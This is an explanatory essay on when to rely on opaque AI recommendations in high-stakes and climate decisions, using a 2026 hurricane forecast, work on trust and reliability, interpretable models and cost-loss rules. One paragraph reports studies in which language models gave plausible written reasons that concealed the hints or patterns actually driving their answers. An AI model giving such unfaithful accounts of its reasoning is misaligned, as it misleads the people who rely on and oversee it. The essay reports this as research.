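# When to Trust Opaque AI Recommendations in High-Stakes and Climate-Critical Decisions

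## What an opaque recommendation is and what trusting one means

An AI system is opaque when its users cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs, because it is too complex, its owner keeps it secret, or both. Many opaque systems produce recommendations, which a person or institution can accept or reject before anyone acts. For example, a hospital may get a risk score for a patient, or a weather service a forecast track for a storm. Doctors and lenders have argued for years about when to accept such recommendations, and weather forecasters joined the debate in 2025 and 2026, as national forecasting centres began using AI models daily.

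Hurricane Isaias, in October 2026, is a clear example. The storm first appears in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026), dated 6 October, as a weak system in the southwestern Gulf of Mexico with winds of 55 km/h, about three days from the US coast. Forecasters had two sets of models that disagreed. According to the meteorologist Michael Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), the conventional models favoured a weaker, slower storm that would strike Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models favoured a stronger, faster one heading for Alabama or the Florida Panhandle.

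Two days later, the AI models still put the storm further east than the others did. In the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), the forecaster on duty wrote that the official track leaned on the average of Google DeepMind's AI forecasts and on a corrected blend of several models, because those two had performed best that year. He attributed the storm's coming turn to the north to a ridge of high pressure near the Bahamas and a trough along the Gulf coast, but he did not explain why the AI models' tracks were further east. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Lowry said that forecasters do not know why these models get a forecast right or wrong.

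Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on the night of 9 October. It killed at least four people and cut power to more than 670,000 customers, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026). In a preliminary check that Lowry reports, the weather company HurriLab found that the main conventional models predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late, while DeepMind's model predicted the time to within a few hours three days ahead. HurriLab's founder had earlier led the hurricane centre's adoption of AI models, so he is not a neutral judge, but the centre's discussion, written before landfall, records the same split between the models.

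This was one storm, and Infobae also reports that the same AI model forecast the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific poorly. The centre's official forecast of Isaias's strength was 20 to 40 per cent more accurate than DeepMind's.

### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and starts from an estimate of the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. It then solves the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how these values change, a few minutes at a time. It uses approximate formulas for processes smaller than a box, such as a single thundercloud.

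An AI weather model learns from past weather instead of solving such equations. Its engineers start with a neural network, a large formula with millions of adjustable numerical settings, and a historical record, usually ERA5 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 is a reanalysis, an hourly record of the global atmosphere that the centre made by combining observations since 1940 from stations, ships, balloons, aircraft and satellites with the output of one modern physics-based model, which fills the gaps. WLRN's *‘Big leap forward’* (2025) reports that AI models learn from about 40 years of past weather.

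In a typical training run, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six hours later. A program measures the difference between the prediction and the ERA5 data for that hour, then adjusts every setting slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this many times over the whole record. If *x*(*t*) is the state at time *t* and *f* is the network, training looks for the settings that minimize the average of |*f*(*x*(*t*)) − *x*(*t* + 6 h)|². To forecast ten days ahead, the operator runs the network forty times, feeding each output back in as the next input.

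Earlier AI models learned only from large-scale weather data and predicted a hurricane's track well but its intensity badly, according to Michael Brennan, the director of the hurricane centre, in KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. His staff therefore helped Google to also train DeepMind's hurricane model on the centre's "best track" archive, its after-the-fact record of where each storm went and how strong it was.

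McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom (2024) point out in *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate* that nothing in a model built this way enforces the laws of physics, so it could produce a solution that breaks them. The model is also less independent of the older models than the contest over Isaias suggests. Dan Brown of the hurricane centre notes in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that a physics-based model helped to make the AI model's training data.

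Minimizing average error can also hide dangerous outcomes. Suppose that of ten past storms in the same situation, nine stayed at 60 knots and one rapidly strengthened to 120. The single forecast with the smallest average squared error is 66 knots, which matches none of the ten storms and does not show that one could reach 120.

An ensemble partly addresses this last problem. A deterministic forecast gives one future, while an ensemble gives many, each from a slightly different starting estimate (nobody knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly) or, in some AI models, from fresh random numbers on each run. If 300 of 1,000 runs bring hurricane winds to a town, the forecast probability is 30 per cent, and the storm that rapidly strengthens to 120 knots still appears in a minority of the runs. Large ensembles are practical with AI models because, once trained, they need little computing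 power to run. DeepMind's can generate 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone, The Straits Times reports. A consensus forecast, by contrast, blends the outputs of several separate models.

### Where the opacity comes from

The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguished three sources of opacity that people often confuse, and the remedy differs for each. The first is secrecy. The maker of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, treats its formula as a trade secret, and disclosing it would solve the problem. The second is the user's lack of training. A judge may be unable to read code that any programmer could read, so disclosure alone would not help, but a course or a hired expert would. An institution with enough money can provide either if it chooses to.

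The last is complexity, which neither disclosure nor training can overcome. In 2023, Google DeepMind published the code and roughly 37 million settings of GraphCast, an earlier weather model, for anyone to download. Even an expert can't tell from them why a given forecast has a storm reaching Florida, because no single setting represents a ridge or a trough.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) defines opacity more exactly in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements. Opacity is therefore a relation between a process and a person, and it can change as the person learns.

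Humphreys was writing about computer simulation in general, and by his definition conventional hurricane models are opaque too, because no human being can check the billions of steps in a physics-based forecast. Forecasters do know the equations, which they accept on other grounds, and the program is built in separate parts, so a specialist can sometimes trace an error to, say, the treatment of clouds and repair it. This is a real advantage over the AI model, but one of degree. The fact that nobody can follow the AI model is therefore not enough reason to reject it, since the same reasoning would rule out most modern forecasting.

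Disclosure has some value even when it cannot make a model's reasoning readable. Brennan told CNN, in an article carried by KSL, that his forecasters are comfortable with DeepMind's model partly because they know what data went into it. Knowing this helps them judge what kinds of storms the model could have learned about, though it does not explain any one forecast.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

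*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the later research builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and it does not always follow trust. A forecaster with ten minutes to her deadline may rely on a model she does not trust, or leave a model she trusts unused because she already has her answer. Willingness is the part of trust that matters for decisions, so trusting a system here means being willing to rely on it when its errors could harm you.

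Lee and See also identify three grounds on which people trust a machine: how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers meant it for. With an opaque system, people mostly can't base their trust on how it works.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in terms of a contract, a stated expectation that the system is supposed to meet. A person trusts a model with respect to a contract if they believe the model can fulfil it and accept being vulnerable if it does not. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can in fact fulfil it. People can therefore trust a model that is not trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is. The contract also includes its context, so placing an Atlantic landfall to within 100 km three days ahead is a different contract from forecasting the peak wind. On the evidence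 of Isaias, DeepMind's model deserved more trust on landfall than on peak wind.

Even to trust that a model is correct, a user needs a way to tell the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, and average accuracy does not provide one. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a yes-or-no classifier that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. If it is right in 90 per cent of cases from one group and 10 per cent from another group of equal size, its overall accuracy is still 50 per cent. But a user who knows this pattern can be right 90 per cent of the time by accepting its answers for the first group and reversing them for the second.

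On their account, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, which can be tested by asking whether the trust would fall if somebody secretly made the model worse. They call warranted trust intrinsic if the user understands the system's reasoning and finds that it matches what good reasoning should look like, as with a doctor who cites respectable studies. It is extrinsic if it comes from the system's behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. Opacity rules out most intrinsic trust. Extrinsic trust depends entirely on the quality of the testing, because a track record supports trust only if the cases in it resemble the cases to come.

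The hurricane centre's trust in DeepMind's track forecasts looks warranted by this test. Brennan cited the model's performance, after the centre had tried it out through the 2025 season, and its consistency from one run to the next. Performance is the right sort of reason, and the centre would presumably have relied on the model less if its errors had grown. Consistency is a weaker reason, since a model can be consistently wrong. The trust would have been equally warranted on 8 October if the storm had then gone to Louisiana instead of making landfall at Destin.

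As an example of unwarranted trust, Jacovi and colleagues cite a medical case from Ghassemi and colleagues, in which a tool's interface could raise doctors' confidence in it without significantly raising their accuracy. Trust based on an attractive interface is unwarranted because it would persist however much the model got worse. It would be unwarranted even if the model were excellent and the trust did no harm. Habit can have the same effect, and psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

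Distrust can also be unwarranted. For example, a county emergency manager might reject the AI track forecast for Isaias because a chatbot once invented a legal citation for her. The chatbot's error explains her distrust, but it has nothing to do with how well the hurricane model predicts where a storm will make landfall.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting machines. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier (1986) distinguishes trust from reliance by the possibility of betrayal. A person whose trust fails has been wronged, whereas someone who relied on a shelf that fell down is only disappointed. Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, concludes that AI can only be relied on, because it has no feelings towards us and cannot be held responsible for what it does. Jacovi and colleagues partly agree, and would use the word "reliance" for automation to which the user attributes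 no intentions, presumably including a hurricane model.

The objection to the word "trust" seems right about responsibility. If a forecast fails, people at Google and the hurricane centre are responsible, and talk of "trusting the AI" can hide that. But a resident deciding whether to evacuate Destin needs to know how often the AI is wrong, whether we call it "trusting" the AI or "relying" on it.

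### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers use the word "calibrated" for both people's trust and a system's probabilities. Trust calibration is how well people's trust in a system matches its reliability. Probability calibration is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecast is well calibrated, hurricane winds arrive on 30 per cent of the occasions when it gives them a 30 per cent chance.

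A system can have calibrated probabilities without its users having calibrated trust, and the reverse. If a hurricane hits a town one year in twenty, a forecaster who announces a 5 per cent chance every year has perfectly calibrated probabilities. But his forecasts don't help the town decide which year to board up its windows, so anyone who relies heavily on them has badly calibrated trust. Conversely, a model may assign a 60 per cent probability to events that happen 30 per cent of the time. Its probabilities are poorly calibrated, but an experienced user who has learned to halve them can still trust it the right amount.

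### What makes a decision high-stakes and climate-critical

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake would do great or irreversible harm. Some mistakes can do much more harm than others. Failing to evacuate a stretch of coast that a storm hits can kill people, while evacuating one that it misses wastes money and some of the public's patience. Errors in timing matter too. If a forecast puts landfall a day too late, a household that plans around it may be on the road during the storm.

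Many medical decisions are high-stakes in this sense. Climate-critical decisions, whose outcomes depend on weather or climate, tend to bring further difficulties. The events that matter most are rare, so there are few past cases to learn from or test on, and conditions are changing. During Isaias the Gulf was about 1.5 °C warmer than normal, and the climate scientist Kristina Dahl said in CityNews' *El Niño’s storm-killer winds and climate’s warming waters in fight over future* (2026) that climate change had made water that warm 100 to 500 times more likely. That estimate comes from her own organisation, but even a much smaller figure would mean that a record of the past 40 years contains few similar conditions.

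Hurricane forecasts also get feedback much sooner than long-range climate projections. The forecasters who backed the AI track on 6 October knew by the 10th whether they had been right, and every storm gives them another test. An engineer who uses an AI projection of the 2080s to set the height of a sea wall will have retired long before anyone can check the projection.

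## Whether to use an opaque system at all

The National Hurricane Center did not have to use DeepMind's model for Isaias. It had conventional models, built on equations its forecasters know, and it could have kept to them on principle. The case for such a principle runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody should take a high-stakes action on a recommendation unless they are justified in accepting it.
2. Being justified in accepting a recommendation requires access to the reasons for it.
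3. An opaque system gives no access to its reasons.

If all three premises are true, nobody should act on an opaque recommendation when the stakes are high, however good its record.

The demand for justification is the least controversial. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that responsible people can't simply assume that a computed result is correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. But a mayor who evacuates a town on a 30 per cent chance of hurricane winds does not believe that the storm will hit, so she has to justify accepting the probability instead. She would also have to justify ignoring the forecast, because leaving people where they are is a high-stakes decision too. She is therefore choosing between the opaque forecast and whatever she would use in its place.

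### When a readable model does as well

An interpretable model is sometimes just as good as an opaque one. Its makers restrict its form so that users can follow it, as with a short list of rules or a risk score that a doctor can add up by hand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that interpretable models are usually just as good, and that people should use them when they are.

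Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns each record something familiar, such as age or number of arrests. She finds that simple and complex methods are usually about equally accurate on such data once an analyst has prepared it well. She compares COMPAS, a secret reoffending score that uses more than 130 factors, with a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. COMPAS and the three-rule model had similar rates of true and false alarms on records from Broward County, Florida.

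The longer form also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

A computer can search for short models directly. The method behind the three rules looks for the model that minimizes

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the accuracy the designer would give up to have one rule fewer. Suppose a three-rule model misclassifies 34 per cent of cases and a ten-rule model 30 per cent. With λ at 0.01 the totals are 0.37 and 0.40, so the short model wins. With λ at 0.001 they are 0.343 and 0.31, and the long one does. The designer has to state what simplicity is worth.

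Readability can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models let her team find and correct errors in the data, which helped far more than the choice of algorithm.

An interpretable model also lets users add what they know. COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge using the three-rule model can see what it leaves out. With an opaque weather model, a forecaster may learn that an aircraft has just measured a lower pressure than the model started from, but he can't tell how far to adjust the model's track.

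Rudin cites the 2018 California wildfires, when a proprietary model from BreezoMeter rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. She writes that the US government's index would have been reliable, and that outsiders will never learn what went wrong with BreezoMeter's model. A readable model could also have failed that day, but someone could have found the fault.

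Rudin writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box, but the fields she lists are healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and finance. Forecasting a hurricane's track may need one. The input to a global weather model is millions of numbers on a grid, and no short list of rules can predict a landfall from them. The closest readable alternative is the physics-based model, which predicted the track of Isaias less accurately. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* raises the same objection in biology, that many real problems are too hard for models people can read.

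*No silver bullet* points out that there is no rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and argues that even models called interpretable need explaining. Rudin accepts that the meaning of "interpretable" varies by field. For a practical choice, it is enough to ask whether the people who must make the decision can follow the model.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

When the opaque system is more accurate, the remaining dispute is whether people need to know the reasons for a recommendation to be justified in following it. Medicine has never required this kind of explanation for treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilize mood without being sure how it does so.

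The philosopher Alex John London used this history in 2019 to defend opaque AI in medicine. *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, by Ratti and Zuchowski, quotes his claim that medical knowledge is itself "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Doctors often know only that a treatment is associated with recovery. They justify the treatment with a randomized trial, which assigns patients to it by chance and compares the outcomes, without needing a theory of how it works. London wants AI systems to be justified the same way, one task at a time. He adds that a plausible theory can do harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer's return, until trials showed that it was false.

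Hospitals have begun to run such trials on AI. Ratti and Zuchowski describe one that assigned 80,033 women having breast screening to either two human readers or one reader working with an AI system. Early results showed similar rates of cancer detection in both groups and significantly less work for staff with the AI system. Hospitals can learn this from the trial without seeing inside the network.

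London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models leads to avoidable deaths, and he calls it a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that their preference matters to designers. This is a fair point about adoption, since a system can't save lives if doctors don't use it, but it doesn't show that doctors are right to prefer the interpretable system.

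The comparison with drugs has a more serious weakness. Experience shows that trials work for drugs, but Ratti and Zuchowski point to faults of machine learning that opacity hides. Suppose a network learned in 2020 to recognize COVID-19 partly from loss of smell, which then became less common as the virus mutated. Doctors could have foreseen the problem only if they had known that the network relied on that symptom. A hospital can also replace its scanners over a weekend, while the body's response to a drug like aspirin changes little over decades.

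### Reliability in place of reasons

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) offers a general theory of how people can be justified in a belief without access to the reasons for it. Since nobody can check every step of a large computation, the paper draws on reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. For example, a person who reads the time from a good clock is justified in believing it, even if she doesn't know how the clock works.

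Under computational reliabilism, a belief based on a computation is justified if the computation is reliable. The user must therefore find out whether it is reliable, and the theory includes four grounds for thinking so.

Verification and validation are the strongest grounds for trusting an opaque system. Verification checks that the program correctly computes its designers' model, and validation compares the results with measurements. In robustness analysis, researchers check whether differently built models give the same result. If they do, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one model. Durán and Formanek give the example of two epidemic models for Italy, one that simulates individual people and one that simulates whole populations and the travel between them. Another ground is the history of a method's successes and failures, since competent programmers keep what has worked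 and learn from disasters such as the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. Expert knowledge is the weakest ground, because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

DeepMind's hurricane model did well on validation because the centre had tried it through the 2025 season. Robustness is more doubtful. The AI models agreed that Isaias would go east, but AI weather models usually learn from the same ERA5 record, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated models.

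Goldman's theory does not require people to know that the process they use is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require a researcher to have reasons for trusting the tests she used to judge its reliability. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. In weather forecasting, it ends fairly soon, with measurements from barometers and aircraft.

On this account, reliability requires more than a high score. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory to machine learning, using a notorious case from 2016. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it with randomly shuffled labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the original score did not come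 from mere memorization. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing a man to be a criminal because of his face, whatever the network's score. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to anything researchers know about criminality.

He therefore considers not only technical performance but also how soundly the system builds in the concepts and theories of its field, and whether it has survived debate and replication among competent critics. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes another indicator, whether people and the system do better together than either does alone.

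There is some tension here, because Durán also defines a reliable algorithm as one that is right most of the time, and Wu and Zhang could say that theirs was. The best way to resolve it is to treat the extra evidence as a guide to whether the accuracy will hold for new cases. Without any theory connecting faces to crime, there is little reason to expect an algorithm's score on 1,850 photographs to be repeated on the next thousand suspects.

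### The case outside the record

The main objection to reliabilism is that a success rate applies to a class of cases, but every new case belongs to many classes and may fall outside all the ones anyone has tested.

Suppose a model has predicted landfall to within 100 km for 90 of 100 storms. Eight of the 100 crossed unusually warm water, and the model got three of those right. A new storm is now crossing unusually warm water. The model's success rate is 90 per cent for all storms and 38 per cent for storms over unusually warm water. The narrower class seems more relevant, but with only eight cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 75 per cent. A forecaster who narrows the class further, to October storms over unusually warm water with a ridge near the Bahamas, may have no cases left.

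Durán reports that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, did well in the United States, though critics called many of the claims about it exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, he writes, only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' judgement. He concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

*Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) objects on the same ground to using a model's overall accuracy as the reason to accept a single output. It proposes classifiers that identify where the training data supports an answer and give no answer elsewhere. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that even a reliable model can fail to give knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right does not know the time. The paper therefore turns to a safety condition, roughly that the belief could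 not easily have been false.

The objection matters less for users who make many predictions at once. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for these users, though they can't solve it for a single case. An insurer with 100,000 coastal houses can check its predictions group by group and correct them for the groups where they are wrong, but a mayor facing one storm can't do this.

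The reference-class problem also applies to readable models and experienced doctors. But someone who can see what a model depends on can judge whether a new case differs in a way that matters, as with the COVID-19 symptoms. The best argument for wanting reasons seems to me to be that they help a user decide which part of the track record applies.

### Understanding the parts of a model

Users may be able to get some of that benefit without reading the whole model. In *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science*, O'Loughlin (2026) argues that a climate model's credibility depends on component-level understanding, which means scientists can trace the model's odd behaviour, or its success, to a particular part of it. He thinks knowing which inputs go with which outputs is not enough, because it leaves too many "what if" questions open.

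His example from conventional modelling is CESM2, a US climate model with a high climate sensitivity, meaning it warms a great deal when carbon dioxide doubles. Researchers examined the effect of its scheme for cloud droplets and ice. They could then ask whether the sensitivity would stay high if they changed that scheme, which is a far better question than whether to believe the model. AI models also allow some diagnosis of this kind. Scientists have traced the instability of some networks to layers that weren't constrained by physical laws, or to mathematics unsuited to a sphere.

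This weakens the premise that opaque systems give no access to reasons. An AI weather model's millions of learned settings are opaque, but engineers chose its architecture, training data and physical constraints, and they can change each of these to see the effect. This can explain a model's general behavior, such as why it becomes unstable in long runs, but not a particular forecast, such as why it predicted that Isaias would go to Florida. O'Loughlin acknowledges that these explanations will always be incomplete, and suggests that climate scientists either develop component-level understanding themselves or work closely with the people who build the AI models.

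Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that people can trust an AI program without looking inside it. He reasons that a program is a deterministic function, which returns the same output for the same input (counting any random seed as part of the input), so anyone who can run it at will can learn how it behaves by experiment. He considers this access both necessary and sufficient for trust, and interpretability neither. Acquaviva, Barnes and colleagues (2024) take a more moderate position in *Ethics in climate AI*, advising climate scientists to prefer interpretable or explainable models where possible, and otherwise to probe the system with unusual inputs and physically meaningful disturbances.

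Shen is persuasive about systems that users can only take on faith. If a company sells a flood score and won't let the buyer run the model on cases the buyer chooses, the buyer should hesitate. But running a model shows only what it does, and judging the result requires knowing what it should have done. Nobody can know that yet for the climate of the 2080s, so users have to rely more on understanding the model's components. Shen acknowledges that interpretability can help when data are scarce or when people can't specify exactly what they want from the model.

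### What explanation methods deliver

Many methods are also promoted as explaining an opaque model's output after the fact. Some fit a simple second model to the opaque model's behaviour on inputs close to the case in question. LIME, for example, might list sneezing and headache as evidence for a flu diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Other methods draw a heat map of the parts of an image or weather chart that influenced the output.

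Rudin objects that these explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well can misdescribe how the model produces them. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She also shows that, for one picture of a dog, the heat map explaining the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one explaining "transverse flute".

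With real data nobody knows the right explanation, so it is hard to measure how wrong a given explanation is. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, avoided this difficulty by using synthetic data. They generated artificial maps of sea-surface temperature and calculated an output from each by adding up a known contribution from every point. They then trained a network to predict the output and compared several kinds of explanatory heat map with the true contributions. The network learned the task almost perfectly, but the explanations varied a great deal. Some methods recovered the true pattern fairly well. Others did not distinguish points that raised the output from points that lowered it, or showed how sensitive the output was to each point rather than how much each point contributed.

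Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write out their reasons in plain English, which makes their answers more tempting to trust. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which two models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing worked examples where the right answer was always A. The models chose A more often, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes a later experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted hints in questions put to newer models that reason at length before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so about a quarter of the time. These models are now old and current ones may explain their answers more accurately, but an official still can't assume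 that a chatbot's well-written rationale describes what produced its answer.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a system and help clinicians justify their decisions. Rudin herself describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable" printed on the image, which indicated the type of machine. She says that even an explanation method would have exposed this. These methods are best at finding faults, because one suspicious heat map is enough to start an investigation, whereas a reassuring one is much weaker evidence that the system works.

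Weather scientists have been slow to adopt explanation methods. ECMWF's *Unlocking the black box* describes a survey of geoscience in which 25.5 per cent of papers mentioned AI and only 6.1 per cent mentioned explanation methods. It attributes the low uptake to the time and effort they require, and lists their accuracy and reliability as a further difficulty.

### Reasons owed to the people affected

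Even when an AI's advice is accurate and the decision-maker is justified in believing it, the people affected by the decision may still be owed reasons for it. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes providing information from a further stage of accountability, in which people can question the logic behind a decision and challenge it.

Suppose a county relies on an opaque forecasting model when it orders everybody on a stretch of coast to leave. Residents can fairly ask why, and the county can answer that forecasts give a 30 per cent chance of a surge above their ground floors, and that such forecasts have a good record. That is a real reason, and the county can give it without anyone examining how the model works internally. The order also treats neighbours alike, protects the people it burdens and ends in a few days.

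A national fund might refuse a town money for flood defences because an opaque score ranks it below other towns. Even if the score is usually right, the town needs to know which facts counted against it so that it can correct a mistake or apply again. The mistakes may also be systematic. Acquaviva and colleagues note that models trained on all available data tend to be more accurate where the data are denser, often in the north and west of the world. A system that is accurate on average could therefore be wrong about poor regions year after year, and the people there would have no way to show it.

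The law recognizes part of this claim. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. Rudin complains that the EU's rules call for an explanation without making clear that it must be accurate. The rules also protect individuals rather than towns, and a decision may no longer count as "based solely" on automated processing if an official signs off every score. Blackman, reviewing the medical debate, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against every tool that lacks an explanation. The difference is whether a person can answer for the decision, and an official who only passes on the score can't.

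*From speed to trust* (Wang and Qin, 2026) proposes standard labels for AI forecasts used in weather warnings, along with published summaries of each model's uses and limits. Residents ordered to leave would then know what kind of advice the order was based on, but not whether that advice was right.

### A rule for the choice

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. An institution can adopt both rules without waiting for a law. It should build or find the best interpretable model it can, test it and the opaque model on the same cases, and keep the interpretable one unless the opaque one is clearly better.

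If the opaque one is better, the institution should turn the gain in accuracy into harm avoided and compare it with what opacity costs. Let *G* be the harm that the extra accuracy prevents per decision, *q* the chance per decision of a failure that is absent from the test record and that users of a readable model would have caught, *H* the harm of such a failure, and *K* the cost of extra testing and supervision. The opaque system is worth using if

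*G* > *qH* + *K*.

In a hypothetical county, a missed warning costs $200 million and a needless evacuation costs $10 million. Over 100 threatening storms, the conventional model leads to 5 missed warnings and 30 needless evacuations, which cost $1,300 million. The AI model leads to 3 missed warnings and 28 needless evacuations, which cost $880 million. *G*, the saving from using the AI model, is therefore $4.2 million per storm. If *K* is $0.2 million, the county should use the AI model as long as *q* is below 2 per cent, or one hidden failure in 50 storms.

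The weak point is *q*, because the track record provides little evidence about it. A fault that affects one storm in 50 has a 13 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 storms. Knowing the model's components and training data helps to put a limit on *q*. Keeping the conventional model running alongside also helps, because a sharp disagreement between the two is a warning. The county should also be cautious about *G*, because a difference of two missed warnings in 100 storms could be luck.

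When a decision denies someone a benefit or a liberty, I don't think any gain in accuracy is enough on its own to justify basing the decision on an opaque system. The fund can use an opaque score to choose which applications to examine first, but it should refuse a town only for reasons that an official can state and the town can dispute.

By this rule the hurricane centre was right to use DeepMind's model for the track of Isaias. No readable model had done as well that season, forecasters could still compare it with conventional models, and anyone told to evacuate could have been given a proper explanation. The sea wall engineer, however, can't measure *G* for the 2080s, so she has no accuracy gain to weigh against the opacity and should start from the model whose workings climate scientists can examine.

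## How reliable the advice must be for the decision

Before it sees a flood forecast, a town on a river can work out how good the forecast must be. It needs to know what protecting itself costs and how much loss that would prevent. It helps to do this first, because a town that has already heard a vendor advertise 94 per cent accuracy may be impressed by the figure and forget to check whether it is high enough.

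### The cost-loss rule

David Richardson of ECMWF, in *Predictability and economic value*, dates the standard model of this choice to the early twentieth century. Let *C* be the cost of protecting, *L* the loss that protection prevents, and *p* the probability of the event. Protecting costs *C* whether or not the event happens. Not protecting costs *L* in a fraction *p* of cases and nothing in the rest, so it costs *pL* on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper when *pL* > *C*, or

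*p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose protecting the town costs 2 million and prevents a loss of 20 million. The threshold is then a 2/20, or 10 per cent, chance of flooding. At a 30 per cent chance, doing nothing costs 6 million on average, so the town should protect itself. At 5 per cent, doing nothing costs 1 million on average, so the town should accept the risk.

Real thresholds are often this low or lower. Richardson lists ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI ensemble from Google DeepMind, focuses on ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 for severe weather. People with ratios like these should often prepare for events that probably won't happen.

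The simple rule holds only if the user has two options, can put a number on every outcome, and wants the lowest average cost over many occasions. Protection must also work completely, and the probability must be right.

Richardson shows how to relax some of these. If a flood would do 25 million of damage to an unprotected town and 5 million to a protected one, *L* is the 20 million that protection saves. If the town council can't price the outcomes, it can imagine choosing between paying for protection and risking a flood. Its threshold is the chance of flooding at which it finds the two options equally bad. A council that would pay for protection at a 4 per cent chance of flooding, when the monetary figures alone give a threshold of 10 per cent, is averse to risk, as Richardson thinks most users probably are.

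### When the stated probability is wrong

Suppose that an opaque system gives the town an 8 per cent chance of flooding this weekend. This is below the threshold, so the town does nothing. But when the system has forecast an 8 per cent chance in the past, floods have followed 12 per cent of the time. Doing nothing therefore costs 2.4 million on average, while protecting the town would have cost 2 million. The town loses an average of 0.4 million each time it relies on the uncorrected forecast.

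An error of the same size would do no harm if the system gave 40 per cent and the true figure was 44, because the town would protect itself either way. The town needs the system to be accurate when the probability is near 10 per cent, and an airline with a ratio of 0.01 needs it to be accurate near 1 per cent.

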